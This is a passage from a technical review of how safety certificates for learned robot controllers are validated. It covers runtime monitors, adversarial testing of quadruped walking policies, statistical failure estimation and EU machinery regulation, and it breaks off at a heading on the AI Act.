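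The correction is essential. For example, suppose a system has one mode, which multiplies x₁ by 0.14 and x₂ by 1.001 at every step. The first step brings the state closer to the origin from 97% of directions, yet almost every trajectory eventually grows without limit. Kenanian and colleagues use a similar example to show that a Lyapunov function can seem valid almost everywhere without proving stability.

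This method explicitly assumes that each mode has a positive probability of appearing at every step, either the same for all modes or above a known minimum. Suppose one mode halves the state and another doubles it, but the second has only a 0.1% chance of appearing at each step. A sample of 1,000 steps has a 37% chance of missing the second mode, in which case the state appears to halve every time. An engineer who wrongly assumed a minimum of 1% would put the chance of such a miss at about 1 in 23,000.

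Nobody can supply the minimum for an unlisted contact. The cart doesn't fit the method's other assumptions either. The method draws modes and starting states independently, but the cart's wall mode appears only near the wall. The method also relies on a linear system behaving the same way when every state is doubled, which a wall at a fixed position prevents.

Later work extends the method in other ways. *Data-driven stability analysis of switched linear systems with Sum of Squares guarantees* (2021) uses more flexible Lyapunov functions, because some stable systems have no quadratic one. In *Black-box stability analysis of hybrid systems with sample-based multiple Lyapunov functions*, Banse, Wang and Jungers (2022) allow restrictions on which mode can follow which, as when a foot has to land before it can lift off. In *Data-driven control of switched linear systems with probabilistic stability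 guarantees*, Wang and Jungers (2021) use the data to design a controller as well as to check one. None of these methods can account for a mode that is missing from the data.

### Looking for the wall on purpose

Engineers can instead choose runs that are more likely to reach an unknown contact. If each new run depends on the earlier ones, the chance of missing the wall becomes

(1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)…(1 − r_N),

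where rᵢ is the chance that run i finds it after all earlier runs have missed it. If directed runs raise this chance from 0.24% to 5%, 59 runs give a 95% chance of a contact instead of 1,250.

Directed exploration can therefore work even when the mode is rare in ordinary data, but it requires some clue about where to look. Searching near a known boundary works only for boundaries someone has listed. For the cart, the planner's preferred route is a better clue because it leads straight to the wall. Deliberate searches for a controller's failures use the same idea.

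Aguilar Martín also tried letting the planner learn from its first collision. After every real step, the modified planner compares the new state with the model's prediction. If they disagree, it marks the position that the model wrongly predicted and cuts short any simulated run that crosses the mark. This stops it from planning through the wall, although the model itself remains uncorrected.

This method needs no contacts in the earlier data, and on the cart a single collision was enough at every wall position. With the wall at 10, the first collision came after about 29 of the 80 steps, and the average reward rose from 0.94 to 3.88. The method worked less well in the plane, where the point could get stuck at the edge of a patch, repeating the same failed move at every remaining step. The planner is biased toward routes that lead away from the mark, but in the plane such a route can go through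 the patch as well as round it. With the patches furthest from the start, 7 of 20 episodes still ended with the point stuck. The method also assumes that the first collision does no lasting harm, which is true of a simulated cart but may not be of a walking robot that trips.

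## Monitors that test a certificate while the robot runs

The cart's modified planner detected the missing wall by comparing each prediction with the state that followed. A monitor is a program that routinely makes this kind of check, testing during operation whether a stated condition still holds. If a certificate depends on that condition, engineers could take an alarm as a sign that revalidation is due. Of two recent monitors for learned certificates, one uses the robot's model to check the certificate just ahead of the robot, while the other needs no model and tracks how the certificate's value changes.

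### Verifying only what lies ahead

Checking a neural barrier function over the whole state space takes a long time, but a robot visits very little of that space. At ten grid points per unit of length, checking a six-dimensional box with one-unit sides takes a million points, while checking a one-unit path through it takes ten. The monitor in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) therefore verifies the certificate only in the region the robot may enter next.

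At each observation, the monitor computes a region that contains every state the system could reach within a short time. This region is a local over-approximation, because it also contains states the system will never visit. The controller's future commands are unknown, so the computation accounts for every command within known limits, such as the maximum thrust. A verifier then checks the barrier condition throughout the region. If the condition holds everywhere, it holds along the robot's actual path during that time. A failure anywhere in the region raises an alarm, which may be false because the robot may never reach the states where the condition fails.

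The check itself takes time. Let ε be the interval between observations, and let h now stand for the warning time the robot needs to respond. A check that starts at time t has to finish before t + ε. Its result must serve until the next one arrives, which can be as late as t + 2ε, and even then it must cover the following h seconds. The region therefore has to extend

2ε + h

into the future. With observations every 10 milliseconds and a warning time of 50, the monitor looks 70 milliseconds ahead. The theorem has three assumptions: the region contains the true path, the verifier is correct, and every check finishes within ε. As long as the monitor raises no alarm, the certificate condition then holds for at least the next h seconds.

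The test case is a simulated satellite approaching another, with six state variables and a control step every 0.1 seconds. The barrier function is a ReLU network, so each pattern of active neurons defines a cell of the state space in which the function is linear and easy to check. The monitor checks cells at the edge of the certified set, and only when its region reaches an unsafe state.

| Barrier network | Verification of the whole state space | Average time per monitoring step |
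|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 8 neurons | Proved in 50 s | 2.5–4.1 ms |
| 4 layers of 8 neurons | Proved in 253 s | 2.7–8.2 ms |
| 8 layers of 16 neurons | No result after 2 hours | 2.8–8.6 ms |
| 16 layers of 16 neurons | Refuted in 6 s | 3.1–10.4 ms |

With the refuted network, the monitor raised an alarm in 5 of 323 runs when it looked 4 seconds ahead and in 181 when it looked 20 seconds ahead. A faulty certificate can therefore go unnoticed while the system stays away from the states where the certificate fails. This is acceptable for safety, but the absence of alarms isn't evidence that the whole certificate is sound.

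### A region that leaves out the landing

The monitor's equations have the form x′ = f(x) + g(x)u, with no guard or reset map to represent a jump in velocity. The satellite's velocity never jumps, but a robot's does when its foot lands, which breaks the assumption that the region contains the true path.

Suppose a foot descends at 1 metre per second and its motors can change that speed at a rate of at most 20 metres per second squared. The region computed for the next 20 milliseconds contains downward speeds from 0.6 to 1.4 metres per second. If the foot lands and stops during that time, its speed is zero, which is outside the region. The monitor hasn't verified that state, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

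Allowing larger accelerations doesn't help. A foot moving at 1 metre per second that stops in a millisecond decelerates at 1,000 metres per second squared. If the monitor allowed that acceleration for the full 20 milliseconds, its region would include speeds of up to 21 metres per second, and almost every check would fail.

A monitor can also predict without a model. In *Predictive Monitoring of Black-Box Dynamical Systems*, Henzinger, Kresse and colleagues (2024) estimate derivatives from the last few observations and extrapolate with a polynomial. They tested this on racing cars and a simulated fighter jet. Their error bound holds only if the path is smooth, but the monitor still makes predictions when it isn't. When a foot lands, its velocity jumps, and the monitor would extrapolate that jump. If the last two observations of the foot's velocity are 1 metre per second downward and then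 zero, a straight line predicts 1 metre per second upward at the next observation, although the foot is standing still. A higher-degree polynomial uses more past observations, so the landing distorts its predictions for longer.

The first monitor has a better remedy because its design accepts any method of computing the region. A hybrid version would apply the reset map to the part of the region that touches the guard, continue that part under the next mode's equations, and keep the part that has not yet landed. The verifier would also have to check the barrier condition at the jump. With these changes, the theorem applies to landings, provided the model includes the contact and the checks still finish in time.

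### Betting against a certificate

The method in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) needs no equations of motion. Its certificate, B, is for systems with random disturbances and resembles the one Xia and Cosner use. B is never negative, is at least 1 at every unsafe state, and on average doesn't increase from one step to the next. If these conditions hold, a robot that starts where B is 0.02 has at least a 98% chance of staying safe.

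The monitor tests the condition on the average by betting against it. It starts with a stake of 1. Before each step it chooses a number λ, using only past observations, and after the step it multiplies its stake by

1 + λ·(change in B).

Suppose B is 0.02 and is equally likely to become 0.01 or 0.03. With λ = 50, a stake of 1 becomes 0.5 or 1.5, so its average stays at 1. If B tends to rise, the stake can grow on average. The limit λ ≤ 1/B ensures that the stake never becomes negative.

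When the certificate is valid, no choice of λ makes the stake grow on average. Ville's inequality, the gambler's argument behind Xia and Cosner's certificate, then implies that the stake ever reaches 1/α with probability at most α. For α = 5%, the monitor raises an alarm when its stake reaches 20. This limit on false alarms holds at every stopping time, so the monitor can check the stake after every step and stop at any time. An ordinary statistical test repeated after every step would eventually raise too many false alarms.

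The simplest strategy, which Cao and colleagues call direct monitoring, always bets the maximum, λ = 1/B. Each factor is then the new value of B divided by the old one, so the stake equals the current B divided by the starting B. If B rises from 0.02 to 0.42, the stake reaches 21 and the monitor raises an alarm. If B first fell from 0.08 to 0.02 and then rose to 0.42, the stake would reach only 5.25, because the fall would have cut it to a quarter of its initial value.

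Their adaptive strategy avoids most of this loss. It keeps a running total of recent changes in B, giving older changes less weight, and doesn't bet while the total is negative. In the example, a monitor that bet nothing while B fell and the maximum afterwards would still reach 21. The adaptive strategy starts betting a few steps after B begins to rise, because the total is still negative at first.

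### Alarms when the dynamics change

Cao and colleagues compared the strategies on four simulated cases. For each case they chose 1,000 starting states and ran 1,000 trajectories of 400 steps from each, with α = 5%. The table shows the share of starting states from which more than 5% of trajectories raised an alarm, followed by the highest alarm rate from any starting state.

| Case | Direct monitoring | Adaptive betting |
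|---|---|---|
| Valid certificate, one state variable | 0%, 4.8% | 0%, 0.9% |
| Valid certificate, oscillator | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Same oscillator, extra input from step 100 | 18.1%, 100% | 82.1%, 92.0% |
| Different oscillator, certificate invalid from the start | 24.0%, 69.4% | 79.0%, 96.3% |

Both strategies kept false alarms within the limit. Adaptive betting detected the invalid certificates from far more starting states than direct monitoring, which worked best from states where B was very small.

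The third case comes closest to requiring revalidation. With a stricter alarm threshold early in each run, 47% of runs raised an alarm, yet none of them left the safe set. The alarms were still correct, because the extra input had made the certificate invalid. They disappeared after Cao and colleagues retrained the certificate. That is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the new certificate is valid, since an invalid one can also go a long time without an alarm.

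The guarantee on false alarms covers one run. A robot that makes 100 runs, each with α = 5%, could raise about five false alarms, and someone would have to investigate each one. Keeping the probability of any false alarm across all 100 runs at 5% would require a threshold of 2,000 instead of 20, which would make real problems harder to detect.

### Twenty milliseconds at a footfall

If a foot descends at 1 metre per second and engineers know the ground height to within 1 centimetre, the foot may land up to 10 milliseconds earlier or later than planned, which gives a 20-millisecond window.

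The first monitor's checks took 2.5 to 10.4 milliseconds on average, and Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu put the overhead below 16 milliseconds. If the foot lands just after an observation, the monitor doesn't receive that information until the next observation, and its check can take up to another full interval. The delay can therefore approach two intervals, which is 5 milliseconds for the fastest checks and 32 if each interval has to allow for 16. With a 32-millisecond delay, the monitor would still be using old information after the whole window had passed. The satellite was also observed only every 100 milliseconds, and the foot would descend 10 centimetres in that time.

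A hybrid prediction could avoid this delay by allowing for the guard being anywhere within 1 centimetre of the expected height and verifying both possibilities, landed and not yet landed, before the foot arrives. However, computing two modes takes longer, and a quadruped has 36 positions and velocities, compared with six for the satellite.

The second monitor computes each step fast enough, taking 0.43 milliseconds in a test on a robot arm, but it receives too few observations. The arm's controller ran 20 times a second, so a 20-millisecond window might contain no observation. In the case with the invalid certificate, the evidence took about 300 steps to reach the alarm threshold, which would be 15 seconds at that rate.

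Observing the foot 1,000 times a second would put 20 observations in the window, but they might not add evidence. While B rises steadily, no permitted bet can multiply the stake by more than the ratio of the new B to the old one, however many observations lie between them. If B was level or falling before the foot landed, the adaptive strategy has λ = 0 at the landing, so its stake stays the same even if B jumps from 0.02 to 0.5. Direct monitoring would multiply its stake by 25 and raise an alarm at once.

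The betting method seems better suited to slow changes, such as a worn joint or a softer floor. An engineer could evaluate B once per stride, just before the same foot lands, and test whether it tends to rise from one stride to the next. At two strides a second, 300 observations take two and a half minutes. That is too slow to prevent a fall but fast enough for an operator to take the robot out of service for revalidation. Cao and colleagues' tests don't include a walking robot, so nobody knows how many strides the method would need.

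### A changed mode, a failed condition and a model that no longer fits

The two monitors test the certificate condition, but a robot can also raise an alarm because its mode has changed or its motion no longer fits the model. These alarms require different responses.

Contact detection triggers a mode alarm, so delays and errors in the robot hand's touch signals also affect the alarm. If the model includes the new mode, the alarm requires the hand-over check but usually no new evidence.

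An alarm about the certificate condition means the existing proof may fail near the robot's current state, or B is rising when it shouldn't. The robot then needs a fallback, and engineers need to examine the certificate. The first monitor can find mistakes in the certificate but not in the model, because its predictions come from the model. The second can detect a change in the dynamics, but only if the change makes B rise on average.

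To detect that the model no longer fits, a monitor has to compare observed motion with the motion the model permits. Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, describes ModelPlex, a tool that derives such monitors from a verified hybrid model and proves them correct. The monitor takes two successive states and checks whether the model allows the step from one to the other (*Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, 2018). For the ball that falls on a small trampoline, the monitor would raise an alarm before the rebound, because the ball starts to slow down while it is still above the floor, where the model allows only free fall. Every certificate based on that model is then in doubt, even if the ball stays below its height limit.

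This last alarm is the most direct signal that revalidation is due, but it can also be the most annoying. Suppose a foot lands 10 milliseconds early on ground 1 centimetre higher than expected. A model with only the expected height predicts that the foot is still moving at 1 metre per second, so the monitor raises an alarm even though the robot walks on without trouble. Adding the 1-centimetre uncertainty to the model removes the alarm, but the engineer must prove safety for the whole range of heights. A very permissive model would trigger few alarms but support only weak proofs.

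Monitors can miss a harmful contact for the opposite reason. Suppose a toe catches a cable when B is 0.1, and B rises steadily to 1 as the robot falls. The betting monitor's stake can grow at most tenfold during the fall, so a stake of 1 never reaches 20. The contact detector may report an ordinary landing. The first monitor keeps predicting that the foot will swing freely, and reacts only once the body has tilted far enough for the predicted region to fail the check. A monitor that compares the toe's motion with the model could respond as soon as the toe stops moving, if its tolerance for sensor noise is small enough.

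### What a robot can do in mid-stride

An alarm helps only if the robot has a safe response and enough time to carry it out. *Standing Tall* (2025), a work on predicting falls in two-legged robots, defines response time as the time from the fault to the prediction of a fall, and lead time as the time from the prediction to the fall. *Fall Prediction for Bipedal Robots* (2023) notes that a longer lead time usually comes with more false alarms.

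Cao and colleagues tested a monitor on a simulated robot arm controlled by a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into commands. When the monitor raised an alarm, the robot set its motion command to zero and locked its joints with brakes. The researchers introduced faults such as rotated commands and constant pushes. The arm left its permitted workspace in 83 of 180 faulty runs without the stop, and in 19 with it. The monitor raised no alarm in 30 runs without a fault.

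To get alarms this early, Cao and colleagues lowered the threshold at the start of each run, which raised the guaranteed limit on false alarms from 10% to about 27%. In several runs, a fault still drove the arm out of the workspace within 35 to 39 steps (less than two seconds), before the monitor had enough evidence to raise an alarm. The monitor also raised unnecessary alarms in half of the 30 runs with a 10-newton push, since the arm stayed inside the workspace in all 30 even without the stop.

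Locking the joints would make a walking robot fall. Treat the robot as a pendulum balanced on one foot, with its body at height l. If the body is x₀ ahead of the foot and moving at v₀, its distance ahead after time t is roughly

x₀·cosh(ωt) + (v₀/ω)·sinh(ωt), where ω = √(g/l).

If a robot's body is half a metre above the ground, 5 centimetres ahead of the foot and moving forward at 0.5 metres per second, it will be 25 centimetres ahead after about a quarter of a second. A robot that freezes in this position has already lost most of its chance to recover.

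The robot could instead finish the step, put its other feet down and lower its body. This response needs its own certificate, and the robot's state at the alarm must lie in that certificate's starting set, as under the hand-over rule. The response also determines how early the warning must come. If finishing the step takes 200 milliseconds and each check takes up to 16, the first monitor has to predict 232 milliseconds ahead. A foot lands during that time, so a prediction without jumps can't provide the warning. The minimum lead time varies with the robot and its recovery method, according to *Optimizing Lead Time in Fall Detection for a Planar Bipedal Robot* (2023).

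If a monitor warns that the model no longer fits, a fallback certified with the same model is doubtful too. A crouch on four feet probably depends less on exact contact timing than a recovery step does, but on oil or loose gravel even a crouch may not be safe. *Verified Runtime Validation* adds that a fallback can fully undo a violation only while the action has had no permanent physical effect. A computer can discard a bad command only before it reaches the motors, since a footstep can't be undone.

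Runtime enforcement tries to act before that point by editing the controller's commands. In Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues' *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026), the safety requirement is a hybrid system, and the enforcer can suppress a command, delay it or insert a new one. Their example is a simulated car that has to stay more than 10 metres behind another. The controller issues commands once a second. When it issued a command to accelerate at 1 second, the enforcer delayed the command until 1.29 seconds, when the gap had grown to 100 metres. The enforcer later inserted commands between the controller's own, one to cruise at 5.22 seconds and one to slow down at 10.67 seconds. The enforcer took 4.67 milliseconds per command on average.

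A legged robot could use the same idea to delay a push-off until the foot has landed, but the enforcer can't suppress or delay the landing. Sarwar and colleagues call a requirement enforceable if, in every state that still meets it, some action keeps the system safe, and they prove that their enforcer works under this condition. A car that has left enough distance can brake, but a robot in mid-stride may have no safe action, in which case the controller should have chosen a different step earlier. Their method also applies only to classes of hybrid systems simple enough for the enforcer to compute the reachable states, which generally excludes a walking robot's equations of motion.

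## A trained quadruped controller under adversarial testing

Formal proofs can't yet cover most policies that run on real legged robots, so engineers test these policies instead. One such policy helped a team win the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition for robots in tunnels and caves. It takes 341 inputs at every step, while no network in the 2026 comparison of verification tools had more than 12. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a second neural network to make a robot running this policy fall. They succeeded in simulation and on the real robot, with disturbances small enough to occur in ordinary use.

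### Training an adversary

Shi and colleagues attacked two controllers for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. One is a small blind network that takes 48 numbers as input, describing its commands and the robot's own motion. The other, a competition controller, also receives 208 terrain heights and a short history of joint data.

The attacking network, or adversary, receives the same readings as the controller. Every 20 milliseconds it chooses new disturbances within fixed limits, which for the competition controller were:

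| What the adversary changes | Limit in each direction |
|---|---|
| Commanded velocity | 0.5 m/s forwards and sideways, 0.5 rad/s turning |
| The robot's estimate of its own orientation | 3° in roll, pitch and yaw |
| Force on the feet | 15 newtons |

A disturbance needs at least 0.2 seconds to grow from zero to its limit. Reinforcement learning trains the adversary with a reward of

−1 + c₁·g + c₂·(ω₁² + ω₂²) + c₃·Σ max(0, |τ|/τₗᵢₘ − 1)

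for each step the robot survives. Here g measures tilt, ω₁ and ω₂ are the rates of roll and pitch, τ is the torque at a joint and τₗᵢₘ its limit. The −1 makes it worthwhile to end the run quickly. The other terms reward tilting, shaking and overloading the robot, so the adversary can learn something before it causes its first fall. An adversary that simply tried to lower the controller's own reward never made the robot fall.

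For the blind controller, the adversary could push the body with up to 100 newtons along each axis. Shi and colleagues compared the adversary with four standard tests that used constant pushes, changing random pushes or short impacts of the same size. None of these tests caused a failure in 1,000 trials, while the adversary caused one every time. The 3/N rule therefore puts the failure rate below 0.3% for random pushes, but that bound doesn't apply to pushes timed to the robot's motion.

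People also struggled to find the weakness. Shi and colleagues gave 100 volunteers with a robotics background five minutes each to topple the simulated robot with joysticks. Three succeeded, taking between 4 and 11.5 seconds on average. An adversary with similarly limited information could change its attack only five times a second, but it toppled the robot in 1.38 seconds, or about seven changes. If each change only had to point into the correct quarter of all directions, random choices would get all seven right about once in 16,000 attempts.

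### Three degrees of error on the real robot

Shi and colleagues could not reproduce the foot forces accurately on hardware, so they attacked the real robot only through its commands and orientation estimate. On flat ground, an attack with orientation errors of up to 3 degrees toppled both the simulated robot and the real one, although the researchers stopped the real one just before it hit the floor. With errors of up to 2 degrees, both robots stayed upright. Shi and colleagues don't report how many hardware trials they ran, so the result shows that the weakness is real but not how reliably the attack works.

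An orientation error of 3 degrees is realistic, since motion capture showed that ANYmal's estimate was sometimes wrong by almost that much on a flat indoor floor. But to cause a failure, the errors also have to occur at the worst moments, together with bad commands, and Shi and colleagues note that this controller rarely fails in the field.

Within these limits, no single kind of disturbance made the competition controller fall, but any two together did. According to *SafeFall* (2025), real falls by humanoids also usually have several causes at once, such as a foot that slips during a control delay.

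### What retraining repaired

Shi and colleagues then trained the competition controller further, using the adversary's disturbances instead of the usual random ones 5% of the time. New adversaries could not topple the simulated or real robot when it used the retrained controller, even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees. On a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, the robot quickly lost its balance under disturbances with the original controller but coped better with the retrained one. Retraining had little effect on how well the robot followed the commanded speed, with the average error rising by at most 8 millimetres per second across four kinds of terrain.

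An experiment with the blind controller shows that retraining can protect a robot against some pushes but leave it vulnerable to others. At first, the adversary could push the robot only towards one side, and retraining made the controller more robust to those pushes. Shi and colleagues then trained a new adversary that could push both ways, and it made the robot fall again, mostly by pushing in the direction the earlier adversary could not use.

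A failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the controller may be sound, or the adversary may have been poorly trained or lacked the right kind of disturbance. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not guaranteed to find every weakness.

### Slips, stairs and reshaped objects

It isn't clear how many of these falls began at a change of contact, because Shi and colleagues do not record which feet were on the ground or slipping when each fall began. The 15-newton forces on the feet imitate stumbling and slipping, but they toppled the robot only when combined with another disturbance. On simulated stairs, the adversary turned the robot towards the edge of the stairs, then used the stairs to make it fall. In another simulated attack, a knee motor exceeded its torque limit when a single foot touched down.

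Such a record would need careful interpretation, because a robot that trots at two strides a second has about eight contact changes a second. If they are evenly spaced, every moment is within about 60 milliseconds of one, so a fall is likely to start near a landing whatever its cause. To test whether landings matter, researchers could apply the same push at different points in the stride and compare how often the robot falls.

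The link to contact is easier to see in manipulation. In *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025) searched for slight changes in an object's shape that make a trained policy fail. Their program moves selected points on a digital model of the object, simulates the policy on each new shape, keeps the shapes that cause the most failures and changes them further. On a real arm, the resulting shapes cut the success rate from 90% to as low as 22.5%. Some objects slipped out of the grip, and a USB plug rotated in the gripper when it touched the socket. In both cases a contact stopped holding, a mode change that a certificate for a firm grip would leave out. Further training on a difficult shape raised success on it to as much as 90%.

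### A learned estimate of safety

Adversarial search finds particular failures, whereas Ahn, Bang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Driven Safety Verification for Legged Robots*, estimate how likely a planned motion is to stay safe. Their method needs recordings of the robot running with its controller, but not equations describing the combined system.

The method first simulates many runs and cuts them into short segments. Segments from safe runs get a score of 0, while a segment that begins R time steps before a failure gets 0.99ᴿ, which is 0.90 for 10 steps and 0.37 for 100. An algorithm then places segments with similar tracking errors and scores close together on a two-dimensional map. A neural network learns to place new motions on this map from the robot's current state and the next few planned positions.

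A grid divides the map into cells. Each cell has three numbers that add up to 1, representing the evidence that the motion is safe, the evidence that it is unsafe, and the remaining uncertainty. A cell with fewer than five simulated segments starts with no estimate.

While the robot runs, the program simulates the same motions and compares the outcomes. Where the simulated and real outcomes differ in safety, it gives less weight to the simulated data, and it adds the robot's own runs to the estimate. In one cell, the estimated probability of safety fell from 70% to 50% after the first update.

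Ahn and colleagues tried the method on two tasks:

- A Laikago quadruped kept its balance while balls hit it. After training on 2,048 simulated runs, the program triggered a recovery step when the estimated probability of safety fell below 60%.
- An Atlas humanoid reached for objects on a shelf. In 1,000 runs with random targets, the program correctly accepted 95.2% of the safe targets and rejected 98.7% of the unsafe ones.

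The humanoid would therefore attempt about one unsafe target in 77. The method is accurate enough to help choose motions, but much too weak to serve as a certificate. The accuracy figures also come from a robot reaching while standing, so they don't measure how well the method predicts trouble at a footfall.

Neither robot used a learned controller, although the method could assess one. Ahn and colleagues created the gap between simulation and reality artificially, by making the nominal model's links 20% lighter and removing joint friction and sensor noise. The network places every motion somewhere on the map, so an unfamiliar contact might not land in an empty cell. For example, the network could place the motion of a robot with its toe under a cable among segments from ordinary, safe motions.

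### One failure in 2,800 runs

Adversarial attacks deliberately use the worst conditions, so they don't give a failure rate. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) estimated that a trained controller for a simulated Unitree Go2 quadruped fails in about 3.6 of every 10,000 runs across bumps and hollows. At that rate, random testing needs about 2,800 runs for one expected failure and 280,000 for a hundred. For a failure rate of one in a billion, it may need billions of runs, according to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024).

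He and colleagues reduced the work by importance sampling. A network predicts which terrain is risky, and the test chooses such terrain more often than it would normally occur. The failure rate is then estimated as

(1/N)·Σ WᵢFᵢ,

where Fᵢ is 1 if run i fails and 0 otherwise. The weight Wᵢ is the normal probability of the terrain in that run divided by its probability in the test. Suppose one patch in 1,000 makes the robot fall, and the test chooses such patches 100 times as often. A test of 1,000 runs then contains about 100 falls, each with a weight of 1/100, and the estimate is still one in 1,000.

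The estimate for the Go2 used 119,990 runs with bumps or hollows up to 10 centimetres high or deep. The method can find rare combinations of the listed conditions much faster than random testing, but it cannot find conditions missing from the list.

He and colleagues also trained a specialist policy for risky terrain and combined it with the original controller, which cut the estimated failure rate to 1.5 in 10,000. In 119,920 matched pairs of runs, the combined system succeeded in 681 where the original controller had failed, but failed in 335 where the original had succeeded. The tests favoured risky terrain, so these counts can't be read as ordinary rates. Retraining can undo earlier successes even when it makes a robot safer overall, so an engineer can't count the old controller's passed runs as passes for the new one.

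### What a clean test establishes

Tests on real robots are usually much smaller. In *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion* (2026), Ovinnikov, Sutter and colleagues gave controllers extra simulated training in conditions where a network predicted danger. They then sent a quadruped up and down a fixed staircase and counted the runs in which a shank (the lower part of a leg) hit the stairs. The table compares this with three manipulation tests. *Noise-Invariant Spatial Encoding for 3D Manipulation Policies under Depth Corruption* (2026) describes a robot that assembles a gear, and *DynamicManip* (2026) includes a simulated catching task. In the third test, He and colleagues used an arm that places a banana on a plate.

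| Test | Runs | Failure rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staircase, standard training | 50 on hardware | 66% hit a shank | 52–78% |
| Staircase, new training | 50 on hardware | 0% hit a shank | 0–7% |
| Assembling a gear | 30 on hardware | 17% | 7–34% |
| Catching an object, 200 demonstrations | 100 simulated | 50% | 40–60% |
| Placing a banana, original policy | 50 weighted, on hardware | 11% | 6–17% |

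The staircase intervals are calculated from the published counts. The new training clearly reduced collisions, but its result of zero collisions is still compatible with a collision in one run out of 14. Comparing similar policies takes far more data. *Physical AI* (2026) estimates that distinguishing success rates of 60% and 70% takes about 356 independent trials per policy. Tests that stop as soon as the evidence is sufficient can reduce this number, and *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) reports that they need up to 70% fewer trials than fixed-size tests.

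*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) states that these calculations assume independent trials under unchanging conditions. Trials that share an operator or set-up may not be independent. New conditions are a larger problem. A humanoid in *Robust Humanoid Walking on Compliant and Uneven Terrain with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) struggled with obstacles higher than 4 centimetres, the greatest unevenness in its training. In *Watch Your Step* (2026), the lowest fall rate for simulated humanoids on terrain unlike their training terrain was 5.2%.

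Repeating the same test doesn't solve this. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) points out that a claim about unseen objects depends on the number of objects tested, however many trials each one gets. The same applies to stairs. Suppose a robot climbs ten randomly chosen staircases 100 times each without falling. The 1,000 climbs give strong evidence about those ten staircases, but the robot could still always fall on up to 26% of all staircases.

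### Labelling runs by mode sequence

The score can also leave out important details of a run. With standard training, Ovinnikov and colleagues' robot completed 49 of its 50 staircase runs, but its shanks hit the stairs in 33 of them. In another experiment, ANYmal crossed a 25-centimetre step 300 times with each training method. An existing method, which favours conditions in which the controller is improving, led to shank collisions in 29 of every 100 crossings. The new training reduced that to 11, but foot scuffs rose from 14 to 29 per 100. The training penalised thigh and shank contact but not foot contact, so the robot seems to have exchanged shank collisions for foot scuffs.

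Ovinnikov and colleagues found these contacts by watching recordings. A proposal that goes further is to label every run with its full mode sequence, including slips and contacts away from the feet. Long sequences seldom repeat exactly, so engineers could count pairs of consecutive modes, the same pairs that the hand-over rule checks. Suppose 1,000 independent runs without a fall gave these invented counts:

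| Mode change | Runs that include it | 95% upper bound on falls in such runs |
|---|---|---|
| A diagonal pair of feet lands | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| One foot of the pair lands first | 200 | 1.5% |
| A standing foot starts to slip | 12 | 22% |
| A shank hits a step | 0 | No bound |

The overall result of no falls in 1,000 runs provides little evidence about slipping and none about shank collisions. The engineer could use the labels to see which contacts still need testing. The engineer could then reward an adversary for producing the rare mode changes, since Shi and colleagues found that different rewards lead the adversary to different kinds of failure.

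The counts can also give a rough estimate of what the test has missed. Good–Turing estimation is a standard statistical method for unseen categories. If five mode changes each appear in only one of the 1,000 runs, it predicts about five new mode changes in the next 1,000 runs under the same conditions.

Contact sensors can register a caught toe as a landing, so engineers would need a separate label for motion that doesn't fit any listed mode. Otherwise, a run in which a toe caught would be counted as evidence about landings.

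## What machinery rules say about assessing a robot again

Before a company sells a walking robot in the European Union, it has to assess the robot's risks, show that the robot meets the legal safety requirements and attach the CE marking. Some later changes require the company, or somebody else, to repeat the process. The main rules are in *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. Until then, the Machinery Directive of 2006 remains in force. The new Regulation excludes machines specially built for research and used temporarily in laboratories, such as an experimental walker built for one laboratory.

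### When a modification is substantial

The legal trigger for a new assessment is a substantial modification. A change counts as one if it meets all of these conditions:

- Someone makes it, by physical or digital means, after the machine has gone on sale or into use.
- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- It requires either a new guard or protective device that involves altering the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

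Suppose a warehouse retrains its quadruped to walk faster, which the manufacturer had not planned for. The robot can no longer stop in time when a person steps out, so it needs a new scanner connected to its safety controls. The retraining is therefore a substantial modification. Retraining that made the robot slightly more likely to stumble but required no new protection would not be a substantial modification, even though it increased a risk.

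Anyone who makes a substantial modification to a machine takes on the manufacturer's legal duties and has to perform a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a machine meets the requirements. Non-professionals who modify their own machines for their own use are exempt. If the machine is part of a larger assembly, the European Union does not require new tests for machines the change doesn't affect. The threshold is lower for importers and distributors, who take on the manufacturer's duties if they modify a product in a way that might affect its compliance.

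In its original risk assessment, the manufacturer must cover the software updates it already foresees and any way it intends the machine's behaviour to evolve.

### Machines that keep learning

For most machines, the manufacturer carries out the conformity assessment. An outside examiner, called a notified body, has to take part if a system with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" ensures a safety function, meaning a function that serves to eliminate or reduce a risk. A safety filter that keeps learning while the robot works would clearly need a notified body.

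A walking policy is harder to classify. Its purpose is to move the robot, but it also prevents falls. Most policies stop learning before the robot leaves the factory, and the Regulation does not define self-evolving behaviour. A manufacturer could reasonably argue that a fixed network does not evolve. If that is right, no outside examiner has to assess it.

In one of the permitted procedures, a notified body examines the design and a sample machine, then issues a certificate valid for up to five years. The manufacturer must report every modification, including retraining, that may affect compliance or the certificate's conditions, and the modified design needs additional approval. This threshold is lower than the one for a substantial modification because it doesn't depend on whether the change calls for new protective measures.

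Self-evolving machines that operate with some autonomy must also stay within a defined task and movement space. They must record data on their software's safety-related decisions and keep it for a year. These rules don't require a list of the contacts a robot may make.

### The AI Act after July 2026

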